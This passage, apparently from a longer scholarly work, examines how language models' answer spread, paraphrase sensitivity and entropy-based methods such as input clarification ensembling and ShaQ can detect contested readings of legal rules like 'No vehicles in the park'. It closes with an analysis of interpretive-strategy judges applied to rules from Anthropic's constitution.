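Ten answers per version are also too few to compare one version with another. A model that is evenly divided will still split 7–3 or more lopsidedly about a third of the time. Grimmelmann and colleagues observe that the method amounts to averaging the model's word probabilities over the 20 versions and then adding a lot of random noise. The noise matters less for the overall average, which uses 200 answers per model and has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. The standard error for a single version can reach 16 points, and a detector of contested cases needs reliable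 results for single versions.

*Not ready for the bench* (2025) credits Arbel and Hoffman with five scenarios of 20 paraphrases each, but in their article they reworded only the Ellington question. For a second dispute about ambiguity, Trident Center v. Connecticut General, they asked one question repeatedly without rewording it. In that case, a group of lawyers and investors had borrowed $56 million under a note that gave them no right to repay early. When interest rates fell, they wanted to refinance and pointed to another clause, which set a 10% charge for prepayment after a default. Judge Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, thought the note was perfectly clear, but he sent the case back in 1988 because he understood California law to allow outside evidence even when a contract is clear.

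The same three models rated, from 0 to 100, whether the note's language could reasonably support the borrowers' reading. The mean rating over 100 repetitions per model was about 41. Arbel and Hoffman take this as rough agreement that early repayment was not allowed, but note that some ratings favoured the borrowers.

A mean of 41 is hard to interpret without a control. Grimmelmann and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the text "Rating = __ / 100" with nothing to rate, and nearly half the time it filled the blank with 50, 0, 10, 90 or 60. Weighted by their probabilities, those five numbers average about 37. GPT-3.5 was not among the models that rated the note, so the similarity to 41 may be a coincidence. Asking the models that did rate the note for a rating without showing it to them would have revealed how much of the 41 came from the note.

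### What an average hides

An average near the middle can also come from two very different sets of answers. Suppose a model states its confidence that the park rule bans a particular object under four wordings:

| Pattern | Confidence in "banned" | Average | Entropy of the average | Part due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable middle | 48, 52, 49, 51 | 50 | 1.00 bits | 0.00 bits |
| Stable extreme | 96, 98, 97, 97 | 97 | 0.19 bits | 0.00 bits |
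| Jump between extremes | 3, 98, 2, 97 | 50 | 1.00 bits | 0.83 bits |

In the stable middle, the model's answers are divided under every wording, as the hypothesis predicts for a contested case. In the jump, the model is nearly certain each time, but its answer changes with the wording. Both patterns average 50 percent, and pooling the answers across wordings gives an entropy of 1 bit for each, so the pooled entropy can't distinguish them.

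The last column separates them. It takes the entropy of the average and subtracts the average of the entropies:

B = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σ H(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of "banned" under wording i, n is the number of wordings, p̄ is the average of the pᵢ, and H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability p. If every wording gives the same probability, the two terms are equal and B is 0. If half the wordings give 0 and half give 1, each wording has an entropy of 0, but p̄ is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so all of the spread is due to wording.

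Grimmelmann and colleagues found a jump of this kind in another of Arbel and Hoffman's cases. Jennie and Mark Famiglio had a prenuptial agreement under which Mark's payment to Jennie depended on how many years they had been married when "a" petition for divorce was filed. Jennie filed after seven years, withdrew the petition, and filed again after ten. Mark would owe $2.7 million based on the first filing date or $4.2 million based on the second. Each spouse thought the wording clearly supported their own position, and a Florida appeals court chose the first date.

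Shown the two dates as options A and B, Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave the second date a probability of 1% when it was option B and 94% when it was option A. The average is just under 48%, which has an entropy of 1.00 bits. About 0.81 of those bits come from the order of the options, even though the average looks like doubt about the contract. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved much the same way.

Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in the same family, did not, giving the second date 90% in one order and 100% in the other. Grimmelmann and colleagues also found GPT-4 and GPT-4o less sensitive to order. That fits the expectation that stronger models raise fewer false alarms, but Opus did worse as a detector of contestation than its average suggests. It gave a stable, confident answer, opposite to the court's, to a question on which the spouses disagreed.

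### Two thousand paraphrases

Twenty wordings are enough to estimate an average but not to see how the results are distributed. If a model changes its verdict on 2% of wordings, a set of 20 will include none of them about two times in three, while a set of 2,000 will include about 40.

Jonathan Choi's *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested 2,000 paraphrases for each of five scenarios. *Not ready for the bench* summarises the results as showing that the models were unreliable when the prompt varied, and in different ways. Grimmelmann and colleagues likewise cite Choi for sensitivity to prompts and for wide variation between models. If each model reacts to different features of the wording, those reactions can hardly all come from the legal text. The finding is strong evidence against relying on one prompt to one model. It is weaker evidence on whether the sensitive cases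 were also the contested ones, because testing that would require paraphrasing settled questions in the same way.

Grimmelmann and colleagues tested a smaller change in the wording of Newsom's trampoline question. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model, each of two versions 1,000 times. One followed Newsom in asking for the "ordinary meaning" of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". The other began "whats landscaping mean?" and asked the second question just as casually.

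| Wording | Yes | No | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Casual | 6.6% | 42.4% | 51.0% |

The balance between yes and no reversed, from about 3 to 2 in favour to more than 6 to 1 against. A judge who wanted a yes or a no could have got either by changing the tone. But "maybe" was the most common answer both times. The wording accounts for only 0.12 of the 1.22 bits when the formula for B is extended to three answers. Most of the spread was therefore present under both wordings, and these figures are closer to a stable middle than the reversal suggests.

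### When a new wording is a new question

Critics of the models treat sensitivity to wording as a sign of instability. They argue that if a model gives different answers to two questions with the same meaning, it must be reacting to something irrelevant. The argument is sound as long as the questions do have the same meaning.

Some of the tests by Grimmelmann and colleagues clearly meet that condition. Swapping the names Jennie and Mark in the prenuptial agreement makes no legal difference, yet it raised the probability that GPT-4 Turbo would immediately choose the second date from 18.3% to 49.0%. The rest of the time the model mostly equivocated. GPT-3.5 was also sensitive to legally irrelevant differences in the phrasing of its own answer. If the answer began "the … filing", the model was twice as likely to continue with "first" as with "second", but if it began "the date of the … filing",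 "second" was five times as likely as "first".

The trampoline wordings are less clearly equivalent. The casual version leaves out "ordinary meaning", a technical phrase lawyers use to distinguish everyday usage from special or statutory definitions. A model could reasonably treat the two as different requests, though it is hard to see why that should change the answer from yes to no.

In the loan case, a small change of wording makes a large legal difference. Arbel and Hoffman describe their question at one point as how likely it is that the parties intended to permit early repayment, and at another as whether the language is "reasonably susceptible" to that reading. California courts use the second test to decide whether to hear outside evidence, and it is easier to meet. A reading with a 30% chance of being what the parties meant may well be reasonable. A model would therefore be right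 to answer "probably not" to the first question and "yes" to the second, but a program that treated the two as paraphrases would record a jump in the model's answer.

Such slips do little harm in clear cases. "Does the rule ban it?", "Should a park warden turn it away?" and "Would the council have wanted it kept out?" are different questions, but the answer to all three is yes for a delivery truck and no for a sleeping bag. For the scooter the answers may differ, because one question emphasises the words of the rule and another its purpose. A loose paraphrase therefore changes the verdict most easily in the cases a detector is meant to find. Some apparent instability in these cases may be a model responding correctly to different readings of the rule.

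Irrelevant details also have more influence in these cases. Grimmelmann and colleagues explain the preference for option A by noting that when two answers are both reasonable, their meaning gives a model little basis for predicting which will come next, so features such as formatting count for more. Suppose some quirk of wording divides the odds of "banned" by seven in every case. A 50% probability of "banned" drops to 12.5%, and the verdict flips, but a 99.9% probability drops only to 99.3%.

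A verdict that depends on the order of the options is worthless to a judge, who wants the answer, but it could still help detect open texture if flips happen mainly where the model was close to undecided. That depends on such effects being weak. To move Claude 3 Sonnet from 1% to 94%, the order of the options had to multiply the odds by about 1,800, and an effect that strong would also flip the verdict in many settled cases. The examples in *Generative Misinterpretation* all come from litigated disputes, so they cannot show how often that would happen. The obvious control is to use the same paraphrases to ask about the delivery truck and the sleeping bag, and to count a change in the verdict on the scooter only if the other two verdicts stay the same.

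### Averaging over the wordings

Arbel and Hoffman accept that the choice of prompt is not neutral. They reply that briefs, testimony and jury instructions frame questions too, and that a judge who uses a model can at least try several framings, while a jury hears only one. They suggest asking the model to write competing prompts, looking at the general trend of the answers, and disclosing how the answers varied.

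How well this works depends on whether different wordings mislead the model in different directions. Suppose each wording shifts the answer by an error with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two wordings have a correlation of ρ. The error of an average over n wordings then has the standard deviation

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), 20 wordings reduce the typical error to 0.22σ and 2,000 reduce it to 0.02σ. If ρ is 0.3, the figures are 0.58σ and 0.55σ, so using a hundred times as many wordings brings almost no improvement.

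Grimmelmann and colleagues argue in effect that ρ is not 0. They write that sampling many poor prompts can push a model towards the same irrelevant details. Paraphrases that one model writes from one seed question are likely to share much of that question's slant and formality, and a set of polished legal questions might never include "whats landscaping mean?". They make the same complaint about other repairs, arguing that restricting the model to a one-word answer moves the bias into the prompt and that checking one model against another fails when both prefer option A. Without a reliable measure of performance, nobody can tell whether a repair has removed a problem or hidden it.

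*Contract MadLibs* describes an attempt by Hoffman and Arbel to supply such a measure. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts, described a dispute that the term would have settled, and offered four possible versions of it. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Lay readers chose the original term about half the time, and a panel of frontier models chose it about 88% of the time. Because each contract has a known answer, researchers could check whether verdicts that change between paraphrases are wrong more often than verdicts that stay the same. That would test whether sensitivity to wording detects mistakes, but not whether it detects contested cases, because each hidden term has one correct version.

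Hoffman and Arbel also rewrote the contracts to favour the other party. The share of answers matching the original term fell to 60%, which Hoffman takes as evidence that the models were using the document. A paraphrase test cannot provide this evidence, because it detects only verdicts that change when they should stay the same, and a model that ignored the contract entirely could pass it. Without seeing the contract, the models still guessed the right term 68% of the time from their general knowledge of such deals. A model that relies on what contracts usually provide may give the same confident answer to every paraphrase and be wrong about an unusual clause. In a larger set of 119 contracts from 2025 and 2026, all six models missed the same five, each of which reversed the normal market term.

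## Listing the possible readings first

Another group of methods changes the reading of a rule deliberately, rather than by accident as a loose paraphrase can. A model lists the rule's possible readings, then judges the case several times under each one. The researcher can then see how much the verdicts differ between readings and how much they differ within a single reading.

### Dividing the entropy

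Suppose a model gives each reading r of the park rule a probability p(r), and under that reading gives each verdict v a probability p(v | r). The overall probability of a verdict is the average over the readings:

p(v) = Σ p(r) p(v | r)

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another, in this case how much the reading R reveals about the verdict V. It compares each verdict's probability under a reading with its overall probability, and averages the logarithm of the ratio:

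I(V; R) = Σ p(r) p(v | r) log₂ [p(v | r) / p(v)]

The logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, so the sum splits into two parts. The part with log₂ p(v | r) is minus the average entropy of the verdict within a reading. In the part with log₂ p(v), adding up over the readings turns p(r) p(v | r) into p(v), which leaves the overall entropy H(V). So the mutual information is H(V) minus the average entropy within a reading, or, rearranged:

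H(V) = I(V; R) + Σ p(r) H(V | r)

Repeated sampling measures the total entropy on the left if the samples cover the readings in these proportions. The mutual information is the part of that entropy due to the choice of reading. The last term is the average entropy that remains once the reading is fixed.

The mutual information is the quantity B from the paraphrase test, computed over readings instead of wordings. A high value here suggests a problem with the rule, because different readings may well change the verdict, whereas in the paraphrase test it suggested an unstable model.

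Here are two ways a model could be evenly divided about the scooter, each with two equally likely readings:

| Case | "Banned" under each reading | Total | Due to the reading | Left within readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings disagree | 90%, 10% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Readings make no difference | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In the first case, one reading might count anything with a motor as a vehicle, while the other counts only things about the size of a car. In the second, one reading might ban whatever endangers people on foot and the other whatever disturbs the quiet, and the model gives inconsistent answers about whether a scooter does either. Repeated sampling gives an even split in both cases, but only the first split comes from the choice of reading.

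The uncertainty due to the reading can be called aleatoric and the rest epistemic only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. A competent reader who has settled on the quiet reading could still be unsure how much noise is too much, so the 1 bit left in the second case might reflect a flaw in the model or real doubt about the rule.

### Input clarification ensembling

The method comes from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Researchers could train several copies of a smaller neural network and treat disagreement between them as epistemic uncertainty. That is too expensive for a large language model, so Hou and colleagues kept one model and varied its input. For the question "Who is the president of this country?", a second model writes clarifications such as "This country refers to the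 US". The first model answers the question several times with each clarification attached, and a program groups answers with the same meaning. The mutual information between clarification and answer is the ambiguity score.

They tested the score on AmbigQA, a task that Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) introduced with 14,042 questions from an existing collection. More than half of the questions in that collection were ambiguous. The dataset pairs each plausible answer to an ambiguous question with a rewritten question that allows only that answer. A good detector gives the ambiguous questions higher scores than the clear ones.

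On 200 of these questions, with GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.717. Semantic entropy, which measures the total spread, reached 0.549, barely better than guessing.

Listing the readings can also reveal contested cases that repeated sampling misses. The total in the identity is the entropy of the answer distribution averaged over the listed readings, which can be much higher than the entropy of the answers to the original question. If the model takes "vehicle" to mean anything with a motor in all ten runs on the plain scooter question, and bans the scooter each time, the entropy is 0. If the researcher then supplies the motor reading and the car-sized reading, and the model always bans the scooter under one and always allows it under the other, the total is 1 bit, all of it due to the reading.

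Models often settle on one reading without mentioning it, as Saparina and Lapata (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) measured this in systems that translate questions into database queries. Even when a model could answer every unambiguous version of a question correctly, it returned all the interpretations of the ambiguous version only 12–28% of the time. Unanimous samples may therefore mean only that the model silently chose the same reading each time.

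### Which phrase causes the doubt?

Input clarification ensembling gives one score for the whole input, but someone who wants to repair a rule needs to know which words to change. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents ShaQ, a method that divides the mutual information among phrases. Dividing it is difficult because phrases affect each other. In the paper's example, a man in a suit walks into "the bank". If the man is a bank robber, the bank is not a riverbank, so clarifying one phrase also helps clarify the other.

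Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Imagine the players joining one at a time, in every possible order. Each player's share is the average amount that they add when they join. In ShaQ, the players are ambiguous phrases, and the payoff v is the reduction in entropy from clarifying them. With two phrases, the share of phrase 1 is

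φ₁ = ½ v(1) + ½ [v(1, 2) − v(2)]

The first half covers the order in which phrase 1 comes first, and the second half covers the order in which it comes last.

Suppose someone rides an electric scooter along a footpath at the edge of the park. The model gives even odds that the scooter is a "vehicle" and, independently, even odds that the footpath is "in the park". The rule bans the ride only if both are true, so the probability of a ban is 25% and the entropy is 0.81 bits.

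If the model clarifies "vehicle" first, half the time the scooter is not a vehicle, and no doubt remains. The other half of the time, the verdict depends on the footpath, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. An average of 0.5 bits remains, so clarifying "vehicle" first removes 0.31 of the original 0.81 bits. If the model clarifies "in the park" first, that removes 0.31 bits, and clarifying "vehicle" then removes the other 0.5. The average of 0.31 and 0.5 is about 0.41 bits, which is the Shapley value of "vehicle". "In the park" has the same value by symmetry, and together they account for all 0.81 bits.

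Scoring each phrase only by the entropy it adds when considered last would give 0.5 bits to each, or 1 bit in all, which is more than the entropy to be explained. If the footpath ran through the middle of the park, "in the park" would score 0 and "vehicle" would account for all the remaining doubt.

ShaQ uses language models for each step. One finds the ambiguous phrases, another writes three clarifications of each, another answers five times under every combination of clarifications, and the last groups the answers by meaning. Two ambiguous phrases produce nine combinations, which require 45 answers.

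The evidence for the phrase scores is thin, because the test datasets do not mark which phrases are ambiguous. Lee and colleagues ran a simulation in which a language model used the scores to clarify ambiguous questions. The model changed an average of 5.5 words with ShaQ and 6.5 with only the semantic entropy of the whole question. But entropy fell by 0.039 with ShaQ and 0.033 with semantic entropy, so neither set of rewrites removed much uncertainty.

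### How well the scores detect ambiguity

Lee and colleagues compared detection methods on AmbigQA and on AmbiEnt, a 2023 dataset of sentence pairs. The task in AmbiEnt is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Linguists marked a pair as ambiguous when different interpretations led to different labels. ShaQ's test used 150 pairs, half of them ambiguous. The AmbiEnt task is closer than AmbigQA to applying a rule, because the possible answers are fixed in advance and choosing one takes little factual knowledge.

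These are the AUROC scores for telling ambiguous inputs from clear ones:

| Method | AmbigQA (GPT-4) | AmbiEnt (GPT-5.4 mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Self-consistency | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Input clarification ensembling | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| ShaQ | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Semantic entropy ranks an ambiguous question above a clear one only 57% of the time, much less reliably than it detects wrong answers. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026) found similarly weak results on AmbigQA: 53% with Microsoft's Phi-4 and 46% with Llama 4 Maverick, the latter slightly worse than guessing.

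Semantic entropy may do poorly on AmbigQA because the questions are about obscure facts, so much of the spread in answers comes from the model's ignorance and hides the ambiguity. It might do better on a park rule, which requires little specialist knowledge, but the AmbiEnt score of 0.58 is evidence against this.

ShaQ's lead on AmbigQA is uncertain. When GPT-5.4 mini gave and grouped the answers, input clarification ensembling scored slightly higher than ShaQ, 0.646 to 0.636. With about 200 questions, each score has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so that difference is too small to be meaningful, and even ShaQ's 0.05 lead with GPT-4 could be chance. ShaQ's lead on AmbiEnt is much larger and recurred with two Gemini models, where ShaQ scored 0.72 and 0.76 and input clarification ensembling scored 0.51 both times.

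The Shapley values can't explain that gap, because they add up to the mutual information between clarifications and answers, which the older method also estimates. The advantage must come from how ShaQ produces its readings. It looks for ambiguous phrases first, and its AmbiEnt prompts define ambiguity as a difference in interpretation that could change the label. The older method's scores on AmbigQA also suggest that the list of readings matters. It scored 0.717 when Hou and colleagues gave their clarifying model the 16 most similar questions as examples, but 0.61 in the ShaQ comparison, which used three fixed examples. The answering models differed as well.

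Errors in the labels limit every method's score. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) give the example "Where is the Colosseum?", which can be answered "Rome", "Italy" or "Europe" without conflict. They call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under one interpretation. By this test, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are unambiguous. Verdicts on a rule largely avoid this problem because "banned" and "allowed" do conflict.

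### Scoring the readings without the verdicts

*From Answers to Interpretations* proposes a method that uses less compute because it leaves out the answers. A model writes clarifications and groups those that mean the same, and a program then computes the entropy over the groups.

If each reading has exactly one answer and no two readings share an answer, the entropy of the answers equals the entropy of the readings, so the answers add no information. If the model lacks the relevant knowledge and gives the same answer under every reading, the mutual information between clarifications and answers is 0 even though the question is ambiguous. If its answers change with the wording of two clarifications that mean the same thing, the mutual information is above 0 even though there is only one reading.

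This approach averaged an AUROC of 0.633 across three benchmarks, with models including Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. It also generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens, so it takes much less computation to run.

Listing the possible readings first is worthwhile for finding ambiguous words in a rule, but not for finding contested cases. "Vehicle" can mean anything with a motor or only something the size of a car. A rule banning vehicles covers a delivery truck under both readings, but a motor scooter only under the first. Entropy over the readings is 1 bit in both cases. We have to compare the verdicts under each reading to see that the ambiguity matters only for the scooter.

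Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, go to the opposite extreme and define readings by their answers. A valid clarification must leave exactly one correct answer, and two clarifications are equivalent if they lead to the same answer. This makes sense for factual questions. Applied to the scooter, though, the definition would allow at most two readings, one for each verdict, and would exclude the quiet reading because that reading leaves the scooter in doubt. A detector for rules should therefore group readings by meaning and still collect a verdict under each.

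### When the list is wrong

A reading the model leaves out has probability 0 in the identity, so it adds nothing to the score. If the model lists two versions of the motor reading and omits the car-sized one, the scooter will look like a settled case.

Hou and colleagues measured how much poor lists hurt performance by replacing GPT-4's clarifications with the ones people had written for AmbigQA. The AUROC rose from 0.717 to 0.898, so much of the error in 2023 came from the list rather than the answers.

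Stronger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. Tang and colleagues tested models from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5. The larger ones could reach more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions, but even the strongest fell well short of the number annotators had recorded. Missing information is part of the reason. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about a "national championship", which a model treats as clear if it has information about only one. Similarly, a model can't list a legal term's technical sense as a reading if it has no information about that sense.

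Models omit other readings even though they could have used them. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, models found the right result for 49–66% of the interpretations they had missed when the question was reworded to be unambiguous. Better prompting might recover many of these. *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) instead trains a second model to read the first model's list and add what is missing. For legal rules, researchers can also supply readings based on standard interpretive strategies, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose.

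The list can also be too long. If a researcher asks for two readings of the park rule as it applies to a sleeping bag, the model may add a far-fetched one, for example that a vehicle is anything that carries a person's belongings. If the bag is banned under that reading and allowed under the sensible one, weighting the two equally produces a false alarm with a score of 1 bit. Giving the far-fetched reading a weight of 2% reduces the score to 0.14 bits.

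*From Answers to Interpretations* includes an optional step of this kind, in which a model estimates how likely each reading is. The question "Whose face is on the ten-dollar bill?" could be about Canadian or Australian money but is more likely about American money. For a rule, though, readers may dispute the weights themselves. A textualist would give a purpose-based reading of the war-memorial case very little weight, and a model that assigned similar weights would produce low entropy.

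Tang and colleagues offer a check that doesn't need weights. The model proposes an answer, writes a clarification that should lead to it, and then answers the clarified question from scratch. If the model doesn't reliably reproduce the original answer, the program drops that answer. This removed many invalid answers, especially from smaller models. But the check can only remove answers from a list, and it will miss a mistake that the model confidently repeats.

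Writing clarifications may also hide the ambiguity. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, argue that a model must understand a question to rewrite it, and that understanding an ambiguous question means choosing a reading. They instead make mechanical edits, such as swapping in synonyms, expanding contractions or adding "Hey so" at the start. Averaged over four datasets, their method beat the ones they compared it with. But on AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, the edits that required no access to the model's internals scored 0.63 with one model and about 0.5 with the other two, so the method is not dependable.

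### What to do with the remaining spread

Dividing the entropy is most useful if each part requires a different response. *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (Ziletti and D'Ambrosi, 2026) applies this idea to questions about medical records. "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to patients' age now or at diagnosis. The system asks the user for clarification when the readings differ a lot, and sends the question for human review when answers vary within a reading.

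They tested the division on AmbigQA with human-written readings and five models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among questions whose answers had a high total spread, accuracy was 56.6% when the spread within readings was low and 21.1% when it was high. Spread between readings is thus a much weaker sign that the model is wrong than spread within them, at least when the list of readings is good and every reading has a correct answer.

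For a rule, high spread within readings is harder to interpret, because the reading may itself contain a vague word. A vague word has as many readings as there are places to draw the line, so no short list can cover them. Suppose a sign bans "heavy vehicles" and the case is a two-tonne van. If the model lists limits of 1, 1.5 and 3.5 tonnes, the van is banned under two of them and allowed under the third, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. If it lists 2.5, 3 and 3.5 tonnes, the van is allowed under all three and the entropy is 0. Both lists are reasonable, and the sign gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

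If the model leaves "heavy" undefined, the doubt about the van shows up as entropy within readings, which a system like Ziletti and D'Ambrosi's would treat as instability. Total entropy may therefore be a better sign of contestation than mutual information for vague terms, even though it performs poorly on ambiguous questions. Existing benchmarks can't settle this. The text-to-SQL tests include a "vagueness" category, but it covers phrases that could refer to more than one database column or value, so the possible readings again form a short list.

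A list written in advance can also miss readings that matter only in unforeseen cases. Anyone can now list the readings of "mother" in Blackburn's example, but nobody had a reason to before egg donation. A model should therefore be given the case before it lists the readings, even though this makes it more likely to produce a reading made up to suit the case. Some new cases, like Waismann's radiating gold, may fit no familiar reading, and the model's uncertainty about them will again appear within the readings.

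AmbigQA and AmbiEnt do not contain rules, which affects what counts as a complete list of readings. Tang and colleagues give the example of a question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Someone who asks this usually has one film in mind and can say which. But the council that banned vehicles may never have thought about scooters, so asking what it meant might not produce an answer. Annotators would then have no agreed list of readings to compare with the model's.

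## Telling the model how to read the rule

Lawyers have names for many ways of reading a rule, and a researcher can give the model these methods instead of asking it to work out what "vehicle" might mean. The researcher tells the model to go strictly by the rule's words, then by its purpose, and so on, and checks whether the verdict changes. In September 2025, He and colleagues built a divergence score on this idea and applied it to rules written for AI systems.

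### Reasonable interpreters

The score starts from a set of "reasonable interpreters". Each one follows an interpretive strategy T, which turns a set of rules C into a particular interpretation T(C). A judge J, in practice a language model, then decides whether a scenario s complies:

J(s, T(C)) = yes or no

A strategy counts as reasonable if it relies on the text of the rules (relevance), has some legal or practical support for applying them that way (groundedness), and reaches its verdict through reasoning that is coherent and free of contradictions (consistency). Admitting the scooter because the weather is nice fails on relevance. The far-fetched reading of "vehicle" as anything that carries a person's belongings would presumably fail on groundedness.

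The score is the entropy of the interpreters' verdicts:

P(y) = share of the strategies that give verdict y

D(s) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

With twelve strategies, a 6–6 split gives 1 bit and an 11–1 split gives 0.41 bits. He et al. describe D as an approximation of aleatoric uncertainty.

They ran the judges without random sampling, so each strategy produced one verdict per case. The entropy within each reading is therefore necessarily 0, and all of D counts as disagreement between readings. But when a model is nearly undecided, a trivial difference in wording between two instructions could change its verdict, and D would include that change as a difference of interpretation. Repeating the test with several rewordings of each instruction would show how often this happens.

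The consistency condition is also hard to enforce. The prompts told the judges to give a verdict without explanation, which left no reasoning to check for contradictions.

### Twelve strategies and a scooter

The twelve strategies come from *Reading Law*, a 2012 treatise by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner on the interpretation of legal texts. Two of them stand for whole schools of thought. Narrow corresponds to textualism, which follows the words, and Broad to purposivism, which follows the aim. The other ten are canons, the more specific maxims that lawyers use. Six of the twelve show the range:

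| Strategy | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| Narrow | Apply the ordinary meaning of the words and do not guess at their purpose |
| Broad | Do what best serves the rule's purpose, even against its literal text |
| General Terms | Apply general words broadly |
| Omitted Case | Do not stretch the rule to anything it neither states nor reasonably implies |
| Negative Implication | Treat a list as complete and assume that the drafters left everything else out on purpose |
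| Harmonization | Read the parts of the rule so that they are compatible |

Under Narrow, the judge asks what a reasonable person would conclude from the plain words "No vehicles in the park". Dictionaries usually define a vehicle as something that carries people or goods, so the electric scooter is banned. Under Broad, the judge asks what a reasonable drafter wanted to achieve. The scooter is allowed if the aim was quiet, but probably not if it was to protect pedestrians, so the strategy alone doesn't determine the verdict.

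The purpose-based reading may ban less than the literal one, both in this example and in Fuller's war-memorial case, so "broad" doesn't mean that the rule covers more.

Several of the canons don't apply to the park rule. It contains no list, so Negative Implication shouldn't change anything, and it has only one part, so there is nothing to harmonise. A model that follows these canons correctly should give the same verdict as it would without them. If the model bans the scooter by default, and only Broad and Omitted Case change its verdict, the split is 10–2 and D is 0.65 bits. A researcher who used only Narrow and Broad would get 1 bit for the same rule and scooter.

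### Five models and 56 rules

For their main test, He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. The original rules tell a model which of two responses to choose, so the researchers rewrote them as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize existential risks for humanity". Anthropic has since replaced these rules with a longer document, announced in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), that explains the intentions and reasons behind it. It gives a reader who interprets rules by their purpose much more information than a one-line rule does.

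The scenarios were 5,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges between people and ChatGPT. Five open models from 2024 and 2025 (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B) judged whether ChatGPT's response complied with a rule. They applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations, and the five most disputed rules to all 5,000.

At first, He and colleagues gave the models no strategy for interpreting the rules. They assumed that each model had picked up its own habits of interpretation in training, so a panel of models could stand in for a set of reasonable interpreters. On 20 rules, the models failed to reach consensus in more than half of the scenarios. Among these, at least one model dissented in 86% of scenarios on Rule 47, which requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and in 94% on Rule 3, which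 requires it to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination.

Disagreement is easy to find when it takes only one dissenter among five models. If every case had an agreed answer and each model independently strayed from it 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in half of the cases. Errors at that rate could explain the disagreement on many of the 20 rules, but not on Rule 3, where the models disagreed about as much as if each had tossed a coin. Five coin tosses give a mixed result 94% of the time and have an average entropy of 0.83 bits, and the models' average on Rule 3 was 0.81.

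The judges probably weren't guessing, though. Few WildChat users are discussing discrimination, and an ordinary answer to an ordinary question doesn't recognise a right to equality at all. A literal reader would say that a pancake recipe therefore breaks the rule, while a reader who goes by the rule's purpose would say it doesn't. The judges had no way to answer that the rule didn't apply. The same gap affects the test by He and colleagues, who criticise Constitutional AI for not checking whether a rule applies to the situation. Some of the disagreement is therefore a real but rather dull dispute about whether silence complies with the rule.

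The models' habits of interpretation were also biased. To find these biases, the researchers picked out the scenarios in which the Narrow and Broad strategies led a model to opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict the model reached when it had no strategy. All five models leaned towards Broad on average, but this varied by rule. Broad readings dominated completely on Rule 43, which is about existential risks. Most of the models leaned towards Narrow on Rule 31, which tells them to avoid "toxicity, racism, sexism, and other forms of harm".

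A strong habit of this kind can make repeated sampling miss a contested case. Giving the model the opposite instruction is an easy way to check for this.

### When every judge gets the same instruction

He and colleagues then gave all five models the same strategy and measured the entropy again, on the five rules with the most disagreement. There were 60 combinations of rule and strategy. In 55 of them the average entropy was below the level without a strategy, in two it was equal, and in three it was slightly higher. The best strategy for each rule cut disagreement by a quarter to a third:

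| Rule | Without a strategy | Best strategy | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (recognise equality) | 0.81 | Negative Implication | 0.55 |
| 21 (few assumptions about the user) | 0.59 | Broad or Harmonization | 0.40 |
| 46 (caution) | 0.56 | Harmonization | 0.42 |
| 47 (desire for humanity's benefit) | 0.76 | Surplus Meaning | 0.57 |
| 54 (prefer human control) | 0.64 | Negative Implication | 0.43 |

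Surplus Meaning tells the judge to assume that every word of the rule adds something.

On Rule 3, Narrow lowered the entropy only from 0.81 to 0.79. A shared method should have removed more of the disagreement if it came only from different habits of interpretation. Either the models followed the method differently, or the method left the verdict open, as Broad does with the scooter.

It is also unclear why the strategies helped. Rule 46, which requires a response to "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment", has hardly any parts that could conflict, yet the instruction to harmonise its parts worked best. Only the prompts with a strategy warned the judge that many rules contain ambiguities it has to resolve. Testing a prompt with that warning but no strategy would have shown how much of the effect came from the legal strategies themselves.

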